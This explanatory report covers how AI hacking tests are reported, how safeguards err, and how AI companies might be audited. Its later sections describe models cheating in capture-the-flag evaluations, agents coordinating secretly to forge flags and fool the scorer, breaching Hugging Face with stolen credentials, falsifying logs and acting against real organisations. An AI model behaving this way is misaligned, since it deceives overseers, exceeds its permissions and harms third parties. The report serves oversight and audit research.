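### The UK institute's hardest network

An attack success rate should be published with the goal, the starting access, the defenders, the safeguards, the number of attempts, the budget and any human help. The UK's AI Security Institute reported nearly all of these for a test it published on December 1, 2026.

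The institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. It spent five months on its hardest one, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated computer for administrators. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the builders did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

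| Condition | Why it matters | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Crashing a machine is easier than controlling it | Recover a scrambled form of the research section's administrator password |
| Starting access | An attacker who starts inside can skip a stage | A computer on the network without login details, plus an unintended opening in a router |
| Defenders | People can notice an attack and cut it off | Automated protection on the machines, but nobody watching |
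| Safeguards | Testers may switch off filters that the public faces | Off |
| Attempts | More tries give more chances of success | 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra; 12 for GPT-6 Astra, of which 11 finished |
| Budget | A model that fails in an hour may succeed in a day | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Human help | An expert can rescue a model that gets stuck | None |

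The phrase "every completed run" needs checking, because a tester who decides which runs count as complete can improve the rate. The exclusion seems reasonable here. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the score only to 92%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs don't prove that it would always succeed. Its true failure rate under these conditions could be as high as 22%, by the same calculation that gave 35% for Microsoft's seven known flaws. For most purposes this hardly matters, because a model that fails in one run out of five is still a serious problem.

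The headlines reported the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Constantin. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Carlini and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they described the OpenBSD flaw. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and the thousand runs together cost just under $20,000. If attempts are independent, the expected cost of a success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. At $20 an attempt and one success in 1,000, that comes to $20,000, although the OpenBSD runs also produced several dozen other findings.

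### Which way the limits cut

Several of the conditions made Zero Energy easier than a well-defended company. The institute had switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that makes login secrets harder to steal, because they didn't work well inside its simulation. The machines lacked patches released since September. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network and reach protected services directly, when they should first have had to break into the outer machines. The 100% therefore says nothing about that first stage. (GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opening and failed anyway.)

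Other conditions made the test harder for the models. The network had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate. The models also worked alone, and the institute expects that guidance from a human expert, a bigger budget or better surrounding software could improve the results. The test therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a criminal could do with these models in a real network. It does show that they can carry out a long attack unaided on competently secured machines.

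The absence of human defenders is probably the most important limit. The median attack lasts 15 hours, which would give a security team a fair amount of time to notice it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, suggests that stealth is a weak point for the model. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored only 52% on evasion, up from 51%. If evasion there means avoiding detection, the model barely improved at the skill that matters most against a watchful defender. A future range could measure stealth directly by counting the alarms each run sets off, or by ending the run after a certain number of them.

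Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", but the same model broke into the institute's hardened network in all 11 attempts. The two testers most likely mean different things by "hardened". A test report should list the defenses in place, because readers can learn very little from that word alone.

A report should also list the testers' business ties. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the Zero Energy network. In April, SpecterOps (2026) announced that OpenAI had selected it for a program that gives defenders wider access to OpenAI's models. In June, it joined a second OpenAI program, through which it will bring the models to its own customers. There's no sign that these ties affected the result, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's design. But the firm gains when OpenAI's models look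 powerful, and readers should be able to take that into account.

### Tests wear out quickly

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier and easier range called The Last Ones. According to AISI, the range is a 32-step attack on about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version completed it in 6. With ten attempts each, the Wilson intervals are about 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, so luck could account for the difference. The two versions also had the same name, so a model's name alone is not enough to identify what was tested.

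Eight months after the first version beat The Last Ones, the institute had to replace that test with a much harder one, Zero Energy. OpenAI's models beat it the first time the institute tried them, though the institute's chief executive had expected it to last much longer. Once every new model scores 100% on a test, a regulator who relies on it can't distinguish between the models or see the next jump in capability.

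Another problem with public benchmarks is that their answers become public. ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit known vulnerabilities. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100% on the original version but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Either the model had learned about the older flaws in training or the newer flaws are harder to exploit, and probably both contribute. The 39.0% score matters more for deciding whether to release a model, because attackers are most interested in flaws that people haven't patched yet.

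### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a success rate of 2% and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Rates that sound negligible soon stop being so:

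| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (Opus 4.6 on Firefox) | 8% | 55% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

A developer's report that a model "succeeded in only 2% of attempts" is not very reassuring if each attempt costs a few dollars.

Real attempts aren't independent, because they involve the same model, with the same blind spots, often facing the same target. Suppose a model's average success rate over many targets is 2%. If each attempt has a 2% chance against every target, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of breaking any given target. But the average is also 2% if each attempt has a 20% chance against one target in ten and no chance against the rest. In that case, 100 attempts have only about a 10% chance of breaking a randomly chosen target. At the extreme, if two targets in every hundred fall every time and the rest never do, 100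 attempts have the same 2% chance as one.

When success rates differ between targets in this way, the formula gives too high a figure for a single target. It works better for a criminal who doesn't care who the victim is. In all three cases, someone who attacks 100 randomly chosen companies once each has an 87% chance of getting into at least one.

The Firefox test shows that many successful exploits can depend on the same few flaws. Mythos Preview started from different crashes but repeatedly ended up exploiting the same two vulnerabilities, so Mozilla could have stopped many of the 181 exploits with two patches. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, the model exploited others. It used four distinct bugs in all, while Opus 4.6 had used one. The count of distinct bugs, four against one, is less dramatic than the count of exploits, 181 against two, but it is arguably more useful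 to a defender.

Attempts can also affect each other. An attacker may pass notes from a failed attempt to the next one, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Or a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who then block the attacker or fix the flaw. The formula does not account for either possibility.

Testers can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing both the average success rate per attempt and the share of targets that the model broke at least once in a stated number of attempts. The ExploitBench results that Anthropic published come close to this. They cover 41 known vulnerabilities with three attempts at each, and give both the best level the model reached in three attempts and the average over all attempts.

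### All five models cheated

Even a well-described success may not be genuine. In July 2026 the UK institute, AISI, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of hacking tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters called a flag. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack. The institute counts it as cheating when a model breaks those rules or takes a shortcut outside the task. Common methods included searching the internet for the solution, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the test software, hoping it would leak the answer.

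The institute used another AI model to read the full record of each run and flag attempts to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

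The margins of error are about 2 to 3 percentage points, so the differences between neighboring models in the table may be due to chance. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others. The institute thinks the way a developer trains a model matters more than its capability. It treats the rates as lower limits because its monitor probably missed some cases.

Many of these attempts to cheat failed. If a cheat works and nobody notices, the score rises without any gain in the skill the test is meant to measure. Suppose a model appears to solve 40 tasks out of 100, and a careful reader later finds that it looked up the answers to ten of them. The original score of 40% is wrong. Counting the ten as failures gives 30%, while dropping them from the test gives 30 out of 90, or 33%. Neither correction is perfect, since the model might have solved some of the ten honestly. For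 a set of tests of AI research skills in its Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic dropped runs with problems such as cheating and had people check every run that achieved the maximum score. Either rule is acceptable if the developer states which one it used and publishes the number of affected runs.

Cheating also distorts comparisons. If two models are equally skilled, the one that takes more shortcuts will look more dangerous, and a regulator might restrict the wrong model. An unnoticed cheating rate of 12% could inflate a score by up to 12 points, which is a small share of a perfect score but could account for all of a low one.

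Cheating is unusually hard to define in hacking tests. A model that breaks into the test software has shown real hacking skill, though not on the assigned target, and in one case the attempt set off a security alert at the institute. The router mistake in Zero Energy is also a borderline case. The builders didn't intend the models to use it, but real networks have badly configured routers too, and a human intruder would gladly have used one. The institute was right to report the mistake as a limitation of the test and keep the result.

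Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models' answers often didn't acknowledge the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Somebody therefore has to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of each run. The institute does this by hand for all the capability tests it publishes, and believes that no undetected cheating has affected those results, though it can't be certain. CAISI, its American counterpart, has built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

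An auditor needs the same material, because a table of scores, however detailed, can't show that a model looked up the answer. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran its own models but gave the benchmark's creators all the results and transcripts to verify. This is cheaper than having outsiders repeat every run, and it would suit companies that don't want to share an unreleased model. But it depends on the company handing over every run, including the ones that went badly.

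### Safeguards make two kinds of error

The Zero Energy tests measured what the models can do with their safeguards off. The public gets the same models with filters and training meant to stop harmful requests, so judging the danger of a public release also requires knowing how well those safeguards work.

A safeguard is a detector, much like a tool that looks for vulnerabilities, and it can either miss a harmful request or block legitimate security work. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. For example, a safeguard that refuses every request never misses an attack but is useless to defenders.

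OpenAI has published a figure for the first error, based on its own tests with requests designed to get around the safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the miss rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by almost four fifths. This is real progress, but at a miss rate of 8.5%, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would still get at least one through 59% of the time.

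The attempts aren't independent here either, but this time the dependence can help the defender, because a company can recognize an account that keeps sending suspicious requests. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk and gives its monitoring systems more context about them. The 91.5% figure also covers only the model's own refusals, which are one of several layers of protection, so the whole system may catch more.

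Multiplying the success rates of individual requests would be just as wrong, because it could make the safeguard look better than it is. Suppose an attack takes three harmful requests. If each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, all three would succeed only 0.06% of the time. But an attacker who has found one wording that works can reuse it, so the true figure could be close to 8.5%. The only good way to find out is to run the whole attack with the safeguards on. The UK institute could repeat Zero Energy on the public version of each model and publish the two success rates together. A fair test would include people trying to get past the safeguards, because a criminal wouldn't give up after a refusal.

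The refusal rate for harmful requests doesn't measure how often a safeguard blocks legitimate ones. To measure that, evaluators give the system ordinary security tasks, preferably real ones from professionals, and count how many it refuses. Because harmful requests are rare, even a small rate of wrongful refusals affects many people. Suppose users send a million security requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A safeguard that stops 91.5% of the harmful requests misses 85. If it also blocks 2% of the legitimate ones, it turns away 19,980 of them, and about 96% of everything it blocks is harmless.

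Filters will block some legitimate users much more often than average. A student asking how encryption works will rarely be blocked, but a tester hired by a hospital to break into its network sends requests that look exactly like a criminal's, and a filter that checks only the text can't tell them apart. Companies should therefore publish the blocking rate for professional security work separately.

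They also have to decide what counts as blocked. Anthropic's public Claude Fable 5.2 passes many security questions to weaker models. A customer who gets a worse answer is better off than one who gets a refusal, but still hasn't received what they paid for. Separate counts of questions answered in full, diverted and refused would show these differences.

### Letting verified defenders through

Companies can reduce both errors at once if they know who is asking. This is the reasoning behind verified-access programs, in which a company checks an applicant's identity and purpose before relaxing the safeguards. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, which SpecterOps entered in April.

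The numerical case for these programs is strong. In the example above, suppose vetted defenders send 200,000 of the million requests, and only ten of those are harmful. Because the defenders' work resembles an attack, the safeguard blocks 8% of their legitimate requests, or about 16,000. Switching the safeguard off for this group would remove four fifths of all wrongful blocks and let through about nine more harmful requests, raising the total missed from 85 to 94.

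Whether that is a good trade depends on what the nine requests are. A dishonest vetted user, or someone who steals a vetted user's account, has a powerful model with few limits and could do more damage than dozens of amateurs who slipped past the public filter, so it makes sense to keep monitoring vetted accounts even after relaxing the refusals.

OpenAI says it also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The same model can therefore have at least three settings, for vetted, ordinary and flagged users, and anyone reporting an error rate needs to state which setting it applies to.

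The vetting also admits some people it shouldn't and turns away some it should admit. Small organizations are likely to be the ones wrongly excluded. A bank can spend two months lobbying for access, but a rural hospital with one technician may not even apply. Partner firms could help. Under OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, security companies such as SpecterOps can use the models on behalf of their customers, so a hospital could benefit without passing vetting itself. But OpenAI then relies on the partner to know who those customers are.

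Companies could publish the number of applications to these programs, the share accepted by type of organization, the median wait, and the number of accounts later suspended for misuse, all without exposing anyone. They already need most of these figures to run the programs. The number of dishonest applicants who were accepted and never caught is harder to know, but an auditor could estimate it by checking a random sample of accepted accounts, in the same way as a random sample of findings.

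## Choosing an auditor and giving it enough access

An auditor can draw a random sample of candidates only if the company hands over the full list, and can look for cheating only if the company has kept a record of every run. Companies currently choose who sees this material, and they are reluctant to share it because it contains trade secrets and details of unpatched flaws.

### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

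*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for giving outsiders this kind of access. Auditors would use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. A developer could pass the first check but fail the second if it accurately reported that 40% of its model's candidate flaws were false alarms and the standard allowed only 20%.

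The plan grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor accepts less without checking and examines the whole organization.

AAL-1 corresponds to best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet possible because the technical and organizational methods don't exist.

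To check a false-alarm rate, an auditor at a low level might accept the company's list of candidates and recheck a sample. At a higher level, it might also compare the list with the logs of the runs to see whether any candidates are missing. At the top level, it would have to establish that the company was not withholding a second set of runs. That is much harder, because the auditor would need to account for what the company's computers were doing the rest of the time. Brundage and colleagues list records of how a company allocates its computing power as one of the things an auditor might see.

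They also want audits to extend beyond released products to models a company uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how it makes safety decisions. The risks in scope are deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. An audit of error rates would cover only a small part of this scope.

Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire automatically when those conditions change.

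The plan's most visible model is financial auditing. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors under controlled terms, so secrecy alone is a poor reason to refuse AI auditors access. But financial auditors can fail too, and after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

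Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organizations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably get more work if companies adopted the plan. That is a reason to scrutinize the recommended scope, though the argument that companies shouldn't audit themselves doesn't depend on who makes it.

### The industry's narrower version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes a more modest role for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's own tests, apply different methods to see whether the conclusions still hold, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The Forum says these assessments can "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes. Its account explicitly excludes broader auditing practices and checks on regulatory compliance.

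An assessor could check a reported error rate by rerunning the test, reviewing whether it measures what it is supposed to, or checking whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. For a claim of 95% precision, the assessor would repeat a sample of the scans, check whether the test set contained a realistic share of sound code, or check whether the result supports the marketing claims about hospital software. The Forum says reruns often reveal subtle problems, such as mistakes in the original test or results that change with small differences in wording.

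The important difference between the two plans is who decides what to check. Under the Forum's approach, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, based on what they consider most useful. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to be able to define the measures and criteria, and to change the scope when something unexpected turns up. A developer that controls the scope can commission an excellent check of severity ratings without asking anyone to check false alarms. Anthropic's first figures for Mythos Preview had this gap, although nothing suggests that Anthropic intended it.

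The Forum is right that few organizations can do this work well. It also points out that assessors lack common technical standards, which makes their results hard to compare. A law requiring every developer to hire an auditor next month would produce many weak audits.

### What an auditor of error rates needs

To check the figures in the minimum reporting set, an auditor needs six things:

| What the company provides | What the auditor can do with it | What can go wrong without it |
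|---|---|---|
| The full list of candidates, including those that a filter rejected | Draw a random sample | The company sends its most convincing findings |
| Logs of all runs, including failed and abandoned ones | Calculate success rates and look for cheating | Failures drop out of the denominator |
| Triage records, showing who judged each candidate, when and how | Recheck verdicts and the merging of duplicates | A false alarm ends up under "duplicate" |
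| The model itself, in a stated version and set-up | Test it on planted flaws and patched code | Recall and the false-positive rate rest on the company's word |
| Computing power | Repeat each run several times | One lucky or unlucky run decides the result |
| Time | Check enough candidates by hand | The margin of error is too wide to be useful |

The first three are files that a company with decent records already has. They are enough to estimate precision, because the auditor can judge a candidate without running the model that produced it. The auditor also needs to talk to staff, since logs rarely record why somebody discarded a batch of runs.

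Computing power for an audit is a moderate expense. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20 a run. At that price, testing a model on 1,000 pairs of flawed and patched programs, with three runs on each version, would cost about $120,000. A university auditor might struggle to pay this, but Anthropic, which has pledged $100 million in usage credits, could easily cover it.

Time is scarcer. If two people each spend four hours on every candidate, reviewing 200 takes 1,600 hours, or about two months for a team of five. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in under eight months, so a review that began on release day would take up about a quarter of the time before the model was replaced. Auditors could start before a release, or recheck only a sample of outside security firms' existing verdicts. Rechecking a sample takes much less time, but only works if the firms judged a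 random selection of candidates.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Companies object most strongly to giving outsiders access to the model itself. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) asked in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* whether an auditor could make up for less access with more queries or more computing power. Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever information the audit allows and estimates, for example, the probability that a reply is a lie.

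The researchers varied the auditor's access to the model, the amount of data (the number of queries), and the computing power (the size of the probe). The lowest level of access was the model's answer alone, the next was the numerical scores behind that answer, and the highest was the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation. The researchers trained and tested probes on combinations of the three resources to find which combinations gave equally good audits. If a lot of access with a few queries works as well as a little access with many queries, the auditor and the company can bargain over how much of each the auditor gets.

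| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the real response, or the response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
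| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure of success | Average error of the estimated gap | How well the probe separates manipulated from honest answers | How well the probe separates lies from honest replies |
| What mattered most | Data and computing power | Access, especially to early hidden layers | The first hidden layer of access, with modest help from data and computing power |

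The fairness task estimates this quantity:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

Data on more applicants lets an auditor measure a gap in approval rates more precisely. Suppose a lending model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, a true gap of 15 percentage points. An auditor who simply counts approvals among 50 applicants from each group has a margin of error of about 19 points, which is larger than the gap itself.

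In the second task, the developer cheats by passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The answer alone may look reasonable, and access to the hidden layers was decisive. The results for lies were mixed. More access did not always help on kinds of lies that the probe had not trained on, but a larger probe still helped.

None of the three is a security task, and the classifiers in the first two are tiny, with only five inputs in the fairness task. Goyal and colleagues offer their method as a template for other audits and treat their scores as lower limits, since a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. The results can therefore guide what to test next, but they don't establish how much an auditor can achieve with a given set of resources.

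Still, estimating precision is much like the fairness task. Both involve estimating an average over many cases, so an auditor of false alarms would probably gain more from a large random sample than from access to the model's internals. Checking that the company has supplied the same model it sells is closer to the second task, and may well require deeper access. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query it did not.

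The study leaves out skilled people's time, the most expensive resource in a security audit. A company can't make up for a shortage of reviewers by revealing more of its model.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The best-documented case of outsiders working inside an AI company concerns an attack rather than an error rate. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

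The agents had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit a flaw in a program to capture a flag. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes what followed. Greenblatt was one of three contributors to the report of the outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On July 8, an agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board in an internal software store that agents in separate sandboxes could all reach. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted there, and they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the answer to any task. But the paper about the test led them to expect that the automatic scorer would fail anyone who had obviously cheated, so they put days of effort into making the cheating look honest.

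The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this. One agent found login credentials for the platform and later uploaded a malicious data set that made the server return unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of other agents were using the same method, most often to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and July 13, and 700 joined the attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

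Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. The company had also missed earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an "internal-only research model prototype" that the company never meant to release. This strongly supports the wide scope that Brundage and colleagues recommend, because auditors of released products would have paid little attention to the model that did most of the damage.

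### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let three researchers investigate. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning.

This was better access than outsiders usually get, and it helped. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was disappointed that OpenAI's own report mostly confirmed what people already knew, and found the outside report far more revealing. That is one commentator's judgment, but the message board, the sacrificed runs and the attempts to fool the scorer are the sort of detail a company might prefer to summarize in a sentence.

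The restrictions were still severe. According to Goyal and colleagues, the main ones were a limit of seven questions agreed beforehand, a ban on querying the main model involved, and OpenAI's right to redact any non-public information. Greenblatt says the agreement covered only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigation also did not cover agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May, or the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, so their work should not be taken as an endorsement of it.

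The investigators state at the top of their report, in a passage reproduced by beSpacific (2026), that OpenAI removed no further information important to their conclusions, except where they say so. This is reassuring about the published findings but doesn't address questions the investigators were never allowed to ask.

Readers debated the arrangement in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, and several quoted further details from the report. The original plan allowed only two days, and OpenAI twice invited the team back when the data proved inadequate. OpenAI told the team that its own researchers couldn't query the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Locking up a model that has just helped to hack another company is a reasonable precaution, but it meant that nobody could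 test why the model behaved as it did, for example by rerunning the same task with a different instruction. A company could keep such a model locked for ordinary research but let an auditor query it under supervision.

The team was also short of time. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, which is less than seven minutes per transcript even if they do nothing else. The team therefore relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. In one case, an AI reader described a malicious change to somebody else's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate lying, but an auditor should still prefer a model from another developer for this work and check a random sample of its readings by hand.

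In 144 hours, an auditor looking for false alarms could check 36 candidates at four hours each. If precision were near 50%, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, or 23 points if two people judged each candidate, since that would halve the sample. An audit of this length could detect a badly misleading precision figure but could not accurately confirm a good one.

In more than 96 of the transcripts, over 7%, an agent deliberately falsified the record of a command's output. The examples that the team saw were trials that were easy to notice. The team found no successful change to the master copies of the transcripts, though agents did alter some other logs. Auditors therefore need records from a system that the model under test can't write to. Otherwise a model could corrupt the evidence even if the company was honest.

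### Who selects, pays and dismisses the auditor

METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy. But OpenAI decided whom to invite, agreed the questions, controlled the building and supplied AI usage worth about $400,000 for the analysis. One LessWrong commenter argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because future access was "entirely dependent on OpenAI's goodwill". This goes a little far, since the report was hardly flattering to OpenAI, but the commenter is right that even an unpaid investigator has an incentive to soften criticism in order to be invited back.

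An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic pays the firm Faculty to do this. Working on site makes it much easier to learn which logs exist and whom to ask about them. It is also harder for a company to keep up a good impression than it would be during a week-long visit. However, evaluators who work with the staff every day may start to see problems as the staff do, and the company can usually end the contract. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. A company could have both, with the embedded evaluator helping the outside auditors find what they need.

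Choosing among auditors can distort a result even when they are all honest. Suppose a model's true precision is 80%, and a company hires five auditors who each check a different random sample of 100 candidates. Their results will differ by chance, and the highest will be about 85% on average. If the company publishes only that one, it overstates the model's precision by about five points. Brundage and colleagues want standardized terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want a waiting period before anyone moves between jobs at an auditor and a company it has audited.

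Government testers don't depend on fees, but they can depend on companies' consent for access. The UK's AI Security Institute gets its access under voluntary agreements with the companies, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. Companies can therefore refuse, and Anthropic has refused to submit one of its models. A particular refusal may be reasonable, but a tester can't vouch for models that companies don't submit. The institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

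Staff of the American testing center reportedly answer to the White House. Political control is a problem because a government may want good news about a national champion or bad news about a company it is quarreling with. The abrupt order in June 2026 to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models came with no public evidence, which shows how hard it would be for outsiders to tell a technical judgment from a political one. Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors to be free from both political and commercial influence.

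### Pooled money, assignment and rotation

One remedy is to pay auditors from a common fund. Every developer above a certain size would contribute, perhaps in proportion to its revenue. An auditor would then lose no income by reporting that a company's model had an embarrassing false-alarm rate. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. But someone has to run the fund, and if the companies appoint its managers, they regain influence over the auditors as a group.

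Pooling the money also does little good if each company still picks its auditor. A regulator could assign auditors instead, which would stop companies from shopping for favorable results. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would go further by placing independent examiners inside AI companies, as the federal government does at large banks and nuclear power plants. It notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in weapons factories to watch the work as it happens, while outside researchers usually arrive at AI companies after something has gone wrong.

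When the regulator assigns auditors, the system depends on the regulator's own independence, which is a serious concern if the regulator takes orders from politicians. The regulator may also send a company an auditor who doesn't understand its technology. It could reduce both problems by drawing at random from a list of accredited firms, and an accrediting body independent of the government could maintain the list.

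Rotating auditors limits how comfortable they and the company become with each other. In finance, US rules require the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years but let the same firm continue. This compromise would suit AI because an auditor needs weeks to learn how a company's logs and triage work, and replacing the whole firm every year or two might leave nobody qualified when so few firms can do the job. Five years is far too long when a company releases several models a year, so the lead auditor might change after a set number of major releases instead.

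Assignment seems the most valuable of these remedies, because a company that can choose and replace its auditor has influence over it even when the auditor takes no fee, as the OpenAI case suggests. Protection from dismissal matters for the same reason. An auditor could deliver bad news and keep working if it had a fixed term that the company could end only for a stated cause and with the approval of whoever appointed it. These measures are unlikely to be widely adopted unless companies have a legal duty to accept the auditor.

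Aviation offers a model for investigating serious incidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates airliner crashes, and the airline can't choose the investigators, set their questions or dismiss them. Manufacturers and airlines contribute technical experts, but the board writes the conclusions. The same LessWrong commenter asked for this kind of access after AI incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports a milder request from METR, that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

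### When the test itself does damage

Giving an auditor the model is also dangerous, because a hacking test can harm uninvolved people. The UK institute, AISI, learned this in July 2026 and reported it that August in its *Incident Report*.

The institute was comparing two practice networks by running seven models on them, 122 runs in total. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute cautions against reading much into these numbers, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and some agents reused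 accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

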